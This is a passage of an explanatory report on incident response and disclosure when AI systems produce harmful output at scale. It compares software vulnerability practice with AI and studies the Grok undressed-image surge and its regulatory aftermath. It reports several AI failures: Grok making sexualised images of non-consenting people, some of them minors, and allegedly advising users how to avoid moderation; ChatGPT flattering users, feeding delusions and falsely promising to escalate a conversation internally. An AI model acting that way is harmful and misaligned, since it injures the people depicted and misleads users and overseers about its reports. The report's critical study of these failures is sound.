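# Incident Response and Disclosure When AI Systems Produce Harmful Output at Scale

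## What counts as a harmful-output incident, and what software security already does

An AI product that writes text, answers questions or makes images may have millions of users, all relying on the same model and settings, so a mistake in either can reach all of them. The product can produce thousands of harmful images or answers before anyone at the company sees the first one. Incident response means noticing the problem, stopping it, removing the harmful output that has spread and repairing the system. Disclosure means telling those who need to know, including the people harmed, other companies with the same problem, regulators and the public.

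Software security has practiced incident response and disclosure for decades. It has common definitions, a numbering system for faults, published deadlines and a standard sequence of steps for response teams. How much of this applies to AI depends first on the kind of event.

### Errors, flaws and incidents

A harmful-output incident occurs when a deployed AI system produces many harmful outputs that share a cause. The following invented cases illustrate the range.

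A photo app adds a feature that edits pictures on request. Over one weekend, users upload photographs of colleagues and former partners and ask for nude versions. The feature fulfills about forty thousand of these requests because the filter meant to block them works only in English.

A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. After an update, the software misreads the unit in one dosing table, and for nine days the chatbot tells parents to give small children twice the safe dose of a common fever medicine.

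A search assistant summarises web information about people. Whenever a parent, neighbour or employer asks about a certain schoolteacher, the summary includes the fraud conviction of another man with the same name.

A shared cause separates these events from a single bad answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, and any large service gives some wrong answers every day. If the pharmacy's chatbot gets one dose wrong in one odd conversation and then answers the same question correctly a thousand times, the company has to correct an error and perhaps warn a parent. If the wrong dose comes from a misread table, every conversation that drew on the table may be wrong, including the ones nobody has complained about. "Many" has no fixed threshold here, and a count alone can mislead, since two hundred copies of the accusation against the schoolteacher all harm one person.

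A data breach is a different kind of event, in which someone obtains information they have no right to see. The response centres on how they got in and what they took. In the three invented cases, nobody breaks in, the servers run normally, the users are ordinary customers, and the harm comes from the system's output. An incident can be both, as when a chatbot repeats private records from its training data to many users.

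*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system for reporting problems in AI products, distinguishes an incident from the weakness behind it. Its broadest term is *flaw*, which means conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm or any harm has resulted. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper gives *vulnerability* the same meaning, and says that safety engineers use the first word and security specialists the second. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Software security defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit to break a security property. The narrower sense is the better one to keep, because it separates vulnerabilities from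 hazards that involve no attacker, such as the pharmacy's misread table.

The photo app's English-only filter is therefore a flaw from the day the feature ships, but the incident starts only when users get their pictures. A tester could find the flaw before then. Longpre and colleagues count a policy violation as enough for an incident, so the company has one even if no one has complained and it cannot show that any picture left a user's phone. The term used for a problem also determines where it can be reported. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that Anthropic's and Google's forms accepted only vulnerabilities, while OpenAI had separate forms for vulnerabilities and safety incidents.

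Responsibility in such an event often falls on more than one company. The *developer* trains a model and controls its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The *operator* offers a product built on a model. The photo app's owner may be both. The pharmacy more likely rents its model from a developer. If so, the pharmacy can read the conversations and correct the table, but only the developer can retrain the model. An *affected party* is anyone the outputs harm or put at risk, including people who never used the system. The schoolteacher has no account with the search company and may first hear of the conviction when a job application fails.

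### One vulnerability from discovery to repair

The usual way to handle a software weakness is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which whoever finds it tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has helped arrange such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

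A photo viewer, for example, might multiply the width and height stated in an image file's header to work out how much memory to set aside. A researcher discovers that with very large values the result doesn't fit in the space the program has for it and wraps round to a small number. The program then sets aside too little memory and writes the picture past the end of it. An attacker who controls what is written there, and who persuades someone to open the file, can run commands on that person's computer.

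CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls the researcher the *finder*. The *reporter*, often the same person, notifies the *vendor*, the organisation that created or maintains the product. A *deployer*, meaning the IT department in a company or the computer's owner at home, has to install the remedy or take some other protective step.

The researcher writes to the vendor, attaches a file that triggers the fault and describes what happens. The report stays private because attackers who learn of a weakness before a fix exists can exploit it unopposed. The vendor's engineers then validate the report by opening the file and checking that the program crashes. Some reports fail validation. CERT/CC warns that some give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the problem, and others concern faults that the vendor already knows about.

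Sometimes the reporter and vendor need outside help. The vendor may never answer, the two may disagree about whether the fault matters, or the faulty multiplication may be in a shared library that a dozen companies have built into their products. A *coordinator* such as CERT/CC can then find the right contacts, pass information between the parties and help them agree on a publication date. Until that date they observe an *embargo*, an agreement not to publish the details. A leak becomes more likely the more parties know and the longer they wait, and another researcher may find the same fault in the meantime.

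The fault also needs a name, so that a vendor, a journalist and a hospital's IT staff can be sure they are talking about the same thing. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue in which every entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2020-27930, made up of a year and a serial number. Organisations authorised by the programme, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), each organisation can reserve one when needed. Ideally, the public record appears with the first announcement of the fault.

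The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality (who can see information), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether it is there when people need it), or as a condition that allows the violation of a security policy. A condition with no security impact should not get a CVE number, and a way round an inherently imperfect detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability. The photo app's English-only filter could well fail to qualify on both grounds, since the pictures injure people but leave the system's own security intact, and the filter is itself an imperfect detection technique. When counting faults, assigners consider whether engineers could fix each one independently. The photo viewer has an arithmetic overflow and a memory overflow, but the second happens only because of the first,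 so the two count as one vulnerability.

The next step is to rate how severe the fault is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by the international association FIRST, produces a score from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the weakness, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's cooperation, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. NVD's bands for version 4.0 are low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10). The photo viewer's fault would probably be rated high, because it gives an attacker control of the computer, though only after someone has opened the file.

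A CVSS score measures how much damage a vulnerability could do but leaves out how likely an attack is. Silvanovich (2026), writing in *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, argues that the severity of a fault has no bearing on whether attackers will find it. This matters more as the number of catalogued vulnerabilities grows. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tally gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. It also finds that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so a deployer who prioritises by score alone will spend most of the effort on faults that nobody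 exploits.

Meanwhile the vendor's engineers write a *patch*, a small change to the program that in this case adds a check to reject impossible dimensions before the multiplication. Under CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the reporter then confirms that the fix works. This step matters because a vendor's initial patch can be incomplete or introduce another vulnerability, which Project Zero (2019) recalls happening several times. The vendor then releases the patch with an *advisory*, a public notice that lists the affected versions, the CVE number, the severity and what deployers should do.

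A security fix protects users only after they install it. Security engineers call the delay between a fix's release and its installation the *patch gap*. In 2025, Tim Willis of Project Zero drew attention to an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", which occurs when the maintainers of a shared library have a fix ready but the companies that build on the library haven't yet put it into their own products. Until they do, their customers have nothing to install.

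### Ninety days, and thirty more

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to make a fault public. Project Zero reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor has little reason to hurry if it believes that only the reporter knows about a fault, but the researchers had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same ones. Google's Project Zero team therefore set a deadline: it would publish the technical details 90 days after reporting a fault, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the fix, provided that the vendor had delivered it on time. The dates below follow Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and the first two rows are the policy's own examples.

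| Vendor makes a patch available | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 after the report | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 91 to 104, with a grace period from Project Zero | Day 120 |
| No patch by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |

For a fault that attackers were already using against real people, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

Vendors mostly met the deadline. As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero had disclosed 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. It reports the other 95.5 per cent as fixed under deadline, which includes fixes that needed the grace period. Of the 1,927 cases since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 within the extra fortnight. The remaining 60 became public unpatched. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, most famously for Spectre and Meltdown,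 two faults in processor hardware, which took 216 days.

It is a good record, but weaker evidence that deadlines work than it looks, because there are no comparable figures for the earlier period of slow fixes. Project Zero cites one vendor that became 40 per cent faster over seven years at responding to faults in the same product, and another that began releasing security updates twice as often. But it also acknowledges that some vendors handled its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed fixes for faults that other people had reported.

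Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, and Silvanovich announced that the period will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Attackers with AI tools can now work out a fault from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details secret after a patch is released offers little protection. Whether even 90 days is still right is now disputed.

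### When the harm is already under way

Coordinated disclosure usually begins before anyone has been harmed, while incident response begins during or after the harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long published guidance on incident response, most recently *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). This revision replaced a 2012 version that described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a post-incident review that informed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that the cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams cannot wait until it is over to apply what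 they learn.

The new model has six functions. *Govern*, *Identify* and *Protect* cover the ongoing work of setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards. *Detect*, *Respond* and *Recover* make up the incident response. Continuous improvement sits between the two groups and uses lessons from every function as soon as they emerge.

Suppose criminals use the photo viewer's fault to attack a law firm. Monitoring software flags a computer on which the viewer has just started a command window. This is an adverse event, and it becomes an incident when analysts decide that it meets criteria the firm wrote down beforehand. The responders then weigh its scope, likely impact and urgency against whatever else is going on. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. The responders also try to find out how far the intruders have got, which the guidance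 ranks among the hardest parts of the job. If they examine only the computer they know about, they may leave the intruders active on others.

*Containment* means keeping the incident from growing, for instance by cutting the computer off from the network. A containment measure may be an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a stopgap for two weeks or a permanent change. Responders sometimes have reason to delay containment because they can learn more by watching the intruder, but the intruder may use the time to reach other systems. *Eradication* means removing what the intruders left behind and closing the way they came in. The team deletes the malicious software, disables the stolen accounts and installs the patch. The two practices overlap here because an incident can expose a vulnerability that no researcher had reported.

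Nelson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of communication that the firm has to handle during the response. It coordinates with everyone involved, formally notifies customers and regulators, answers the press, and may share technical details with other organisations that face the same attackers. To recover, the firm restores files from clean backups, checks them before the computers go back into use, and confirms that everything works. The team declares the recovery finished according to set criteria and writes an after-action report on what happened, what it did and what it learned.

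Much of this would work just as well for the photo app or the pharmacy, but some parts fit less closely. NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, which could cover what happened at the photo app that weekend, but every example that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker. Recovery is also a looser fit, because it means restoring an organisation's own assets and operations. The photo app's engineers could have every server working properly while forty thousand pictures continued to circulate.

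AI systems also strain three assumptions about faults that both practices rely on. The first is that people can reproduce a fault, so the viewer crashes every time the vendor opens the researcher's file. The second is that a fault has a location in the code, such as the line with the multiplication. Otherwise, the CVE Program's test of whether engineers could fix two faults independently would make little sense. The third is that engineers can patch the fault and test again with the same file, so that the reporter can confirm the repair and a response team can safely put a computer back into use. Ordinary software does not always meet these expectations either. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero and a vendor often exchange several messages before they agree that a fault is fixed.

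## Grok's undressed images, December 2025 to late 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with a public account on the social network X. In late 2025, users could tag that account under someone else's post, ask it to alter the photo, and receive the result as a public reply. Over the New Year, users asked for huge numbers of pictures of women, and some of children, in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses, and Grok produced them.

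xAI owned X, so one company was both developer and operator. It controlled the model, the filters around it and the site on which the pictures spread. The names have since changed. SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

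### The surge after 31 December

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" on Grok's website that could generate adult content, including full nudity. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, recounts that requests to undress people grew on X during December. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16, but the chatbot wrote it, so it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI had looked into the images.

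The next day X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. Requests then rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

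Most of the people in the pictures had not asked for them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the affair, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and in nearly all of these the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In some cases a teenager had posted a selfie with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and strangers replied asking for a bikini or worse, which Grok also produced.

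A 23-year-old student who gave her name as Maddie found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her with her boyfriend in a bar. The first had it remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures to X and heard nothing, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a Bloomberg report. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it broke no rules. Other women argued with Grok in the replies. It often responded with an apology and a promise to remove the image, but many of the images stayed up.

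Musk first responded on 3 January by warning users that "Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as people who upload it. X's Safety account posted a similar warning, and X later referred the BBC to that post, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning did not change Grok itself. On 6 January users could still get a picture by asking it to put a woman in "a transparent bikini", Fortune (2026) reported. That day X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

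Authorities acted faster than the company. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

### How many images

The estimates of scale come from outside the company, and each counts something different. Besides Bouchaud's, there are estimates from The New York Times, the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people).

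| Estimate | Period | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images from 8,500 users | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images, with no overall total |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images the Grok account posted on X | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, scaled up to 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
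| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | Sexualised, photorealistic images of men, women and children | 65%, or about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children |

Most of the gap between the Times's conservative figure of 1.8 million images and CCDH's 3 million comes from CCDH also counting images of people other than women. CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, close to the Times's figure, which covers a slightly shorter period.

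Neither figure is a count of victims. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition of a sexualised image includes any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so an innocent beach picture would qualify. CCDH did not see the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real ones, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented.

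CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify its sample, according to Red Hot Cyber. The model's errors and the breadth of the definition affect the estimate of three million sexualised images more than chance does, since a count of 12,995 in a sample of 20,000 has a sampling error below one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 sampled images that appeared to show a child, according to The Decoder. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

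In Bouchaud's sample, which mostly predates the surge, minimal attire already made up half of Grok's output, though the volume was much lower. Google's Gemini, an AI model, classified the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the shares. About 2 per cent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of the sample. CCDH's figure for sexualised images of children was 0.5 per cent. Its wider definition and later dates could each account for the difference.

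Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour, and CCDH's at 11,400 sexualised images of anyone. Oh's hourly count was lower, yet Oh classed a larger share of Grok's images, 85 per cent, as sexualised. If that share held on the day of the count, Grok was posting only about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times's data average about 20,000. Oh may have seen only some of the images, or Grok may have posted fewer than usual that day. Bloomberg's report does not explain how Oh collected or classified the images. A forensics firm, Peryton Intelligence, put the peak at nearly 200,000 requests on 2 January, according to Firstpost. That is also well below the Times's average of some 490,000 images a day, though the gap could be explained if one request often produced several pictures.

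Oh also counted new undressing images on five other leading sites, which averaged 79 an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to X, because the count for Grok included suggestive images as well as undressed ones. But even if only a tenth of Grok's images were undressed ones, X would still have produced more than eight times the other sites' average.

### Paying users only

On 9 January, or late on 8 January according to the Times, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate, the limit alone would have cut output by more than three-quarters.

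Limiting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers did not restrict what those subscribers could ask for. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that many of the accounts making explicit pictures of her were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. In theory X could now trace offenders through their payment details, but the deepfakes specialist Henry Ajder, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, said people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. xAI answered Fortune's questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies."

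People who did not pay could still use Grok's own app and website, which the limit on X did not cover. The pictures there could be far more explicit. On 7 January, Wired and AI Forensics had reported that people were using the website to make fully pornographic images and videos.

By 12 January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. A national block keeps local users off the tool, but it cannot stop someone abroad from altering a photo of a person in Jakarta. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January.

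### The wider restrictions and their gaps

On 14 January, X's Safety account announced that technical measures now prevented all users worldwide, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X restricted image generation by the user's location (geoblocking), barring Grok from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures were illegal. The company also said it had removed "high-priority" material, including child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual nudity.

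Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." His denial did not cover pictures like one CCDH described, a schoolgirl's selfie altered to show her in a bikini, which can be sexualised and harm the child without showing her naked. CCDH's researchers had also taken steps to avoid viewing material that might count as child sexual abuse imagery, so their sample could not show whether Grok had generated naked images of minors. On the evening of 14 January, Musk added in a post that Grok, with its adult setting on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post.

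The measures had a visible effect on X itself. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 per cent on 13 and 14 January. The share was already falling when X made its announcement, so engineers had probably changed the filters a little earlier. By then only subscribers could use the tool, and their requests may have differed from other people's, but that alone is unlikely to explain so steep a fall.

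Testers soon found ways to get around the new rules. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still generated sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined about two thousand user conversations with Grok, found that most of the images showed nudity or sexual activity, and passed suspected images of minors to French regulators. In February Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of people even after Reuters testers had warned that the subjects did not consent.

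Pictures Grok had already posted also stayed online. On 15 January, at least a week after their creation, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Many others could still be viewed at separate web addresses after X removed the posts, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

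### Two regulators without a decision

Ofcom's investigation was still open in early December 2026. It first covered whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had protected users from both. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X had fixed this at once. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to protect children and may return to them.

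If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases a court can order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

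The European Commission opened its own formal case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is investigating whether X did this for Grok's functions and whether X sent it a dedicated risk report before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission has not reached a decision. Its €120 million fine on X in late 2025 was for other breaches, including the site's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

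X looks exposed on the first of these questions. It has published three annual risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The harder question is how much of Grok the Digital Services Act covers. AI Forensics holds that the Act does not currently cover Grok's separate app and website, so the company can restrict the tool on X and leave it available elsewhere. Vergnolle examined how the companies and services fit together and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the risk reports should have included it. The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the first days of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

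### In the courts

By late November more than a dozen people had sued over sexual images that they say Grok made of them, some as minors. In July a federal judge ruled that the women bringing a proposed class action in California could remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation, Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. In September the court refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In a separate class action, a plaintiff who is a minor alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo taken when she was 11. The suit says Grok was chosen because it was less restrictive, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026).

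In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. The company replies that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

In July, xAI sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). By November it was suing at least two users. It also tried and failed to block a Minnesota law, in force since 1 August, that bans apps and websites for generating sexualised images of people without their consent (TechSpot, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*).

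On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers images that a site's own AI generates. The two states rely on consumer protection law and focus on the allegation that the company misled the public about its safeguards while promoting spicy mode. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. Virginia's investigators say that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users which words to avoid. The states seek civil penalties and court orders to end the alleged violations. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

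The company said the same day that people who used Grok for such images had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that classifiers now screen every prompt and every output (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Some users may well have worked around filters after 14 January, but the claim is hard to accept for the surge itself. Users didn't have to disguise the requests that Bouchaud recorded, which were plain ones such as to put someone in a bikini.

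### The steps, early and late

The surge began on 31 December, and X took nine days to limit the tool and two weeks to block the edits themselves.

| Step | When it came |
|---|---|
| Warning to users | 3 January, before any change to the tool |
| Limit on who could make images on X | 8 or 9 January |
| Block on editing real people into revealing clothes on X | 14 January |
| Equivalent limits on Grok's app and website | Not in place by 22 January |
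| Removal of images | Announced on 14 January and still incomplete the next day |
| Replies to people who reported images | Often none |
| Assessment of Grok in X's annual EU risk reports | None in three reports |
| Notice to the people in the images | None known |
| Post-incident report with causes and numbers | None known |

During the incident, the company reported suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X sent 116,850 reports in December and 220,234 in January. Those totals cover all suspected exploitation on the services, so they do not show how much of the increase came from Grok. Investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed.

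## Noticing an incident and estimating its size

Only xAI had the complete record of what Grok produced, yet every public estimate of the number of sexualised images came from outsiders working with samples. A company that runs an AI system is better placed than anyone else to notice an incident early and measure it, but it often does neither because it monitors for other problems or keeps incomplete records.

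### Signals of an incident

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for companies, recommends watching for unusual patterns in outputs, shifts in safety classifier scores, jumps in user reports and unexpected behaviour after an update. Standard security monitoring does not detect these signals. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores how likely a prompt or output is to break a rule. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time.

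Classifier scores reveal a problem only if the classifier can recognise it. The photo app's filter worked only in English, so its scores for requests in other languages could have stayed low while the app produced the pictures. User reports reveal a problem only if somebody realises that an output is harmful. The people using the photo app got the pictures they wanted, and the parents using the pharmacy's chatbot had no reason to doubt the dose.

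When an update causes the harm, engineers can compare outputs from before and after its release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not caught this before launch, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Smaller changes are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT for OpenAI. The rate of a typical kind varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, but the kinds that varied most changed more between models. Some of the variation may have come from other changes OpenAI made along the way, such as new standing instructions to the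 model.

A company that has no signals of its own to detect an incident has to learn about it from the press or social media. By then, the harm has usually gone on long enough for outsiders to notice a pattern.

### Why the company may learn last

In early 2025 some ChatGPT users had long conversations in which the chatbot offered to help them talk to spirits, build a force-field vest or plan a suicide. OpenAI did not see how widespread this was, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The first warnings were emails executives received in March from users describing strange, revelatory conversations, according to an excerpt of the article republished by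 the MIT Media Lab.

The tools to find such conversations may already have existed. Allan Brooks spent almost a month that year convinced by ChatGPT that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. That doesn't show that OpenAI had run the tooling on them at the time. When Brooks finally asked for the matter to go to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler lists among its false promises. A user who believes such a promise has no reason to report the problem another way, so the company loses the user's report too.

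Properly filed reports can also go unanswered. CCDH, the group behind one of the Grok estimates, obtained harmful answers from ChatGPT, including fictional suicide notes written for a supposed 13-year-old, and reported 20 of them to OpenAI. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the only reply did not address the harmful content. A company can read a report without answering it, so the test is better evidence of how the company responds to users than of what it knows.

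Someone also has to read what the classifiers and users flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI says that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that this team can ban accounts.

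A reviewer who spends one minute on each message gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so a million messages would take 100 reviewers about four working weeks. They could not safely work at that pace for long. Microsoft recommends rotating people who handle harmful material and giving them regular breaks, and accepts that this reduces a team's capacity.

AI can do more of the first reading. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations in several languages. It reports that the judges found problems users complained about, problems suggested only by a change of tone, and problems users apparently could not perceive. The last group matters most for a case like the pharmacy's, where few parents would complain. But AI judges are classifiers, so their errors need the same correction as any other classifier's.

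### What the logs still contain

Suppose the pharmacy deletes conversations after seven days. Its chatbot gives wrong doses for nine days before anyone notices, so the first two days of conversations are gone, along with the only record of which parents received wrong answers on those days. Keeping conversations longer would have helped those parents, but it would also have given staff or intruders more time to read many other people's medical questions. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those chats can contain sensitive personal information.

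Investigators also need to link the saved text to other records. Microsoft (2026), writing about investigations of its Copilot and Azure AI services, warns that individual signals don't form a coherent account without a structure for putting them together. At the pharmacy, investigators would need to match each answer with its time, the chatbot version and the dosing table behind it.

Privacy choices also determine which conversations a company can study. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' products that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. These exclusions are defensible for research, but if the pharmacy rented its model through an API, such a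 sample would miss its wrong doses.

A company can partly protect both privacy and its ability to investigate. It can delete the text early but keep classifier scores, times and model versions, which would show when a change began but not what the chatbot told each parent. It can keep a random sample of conversations with the names removed, which would let it estimate how common the problem is but not contact the people affected. It can also suspend deletion as soon as someone declares an incident, though that saves only what hasn't already been deleted. Microsoft advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, and expects compromises on both.

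### From a rate to a number of cases

The basic estimate of an incident's size is a multiplication:

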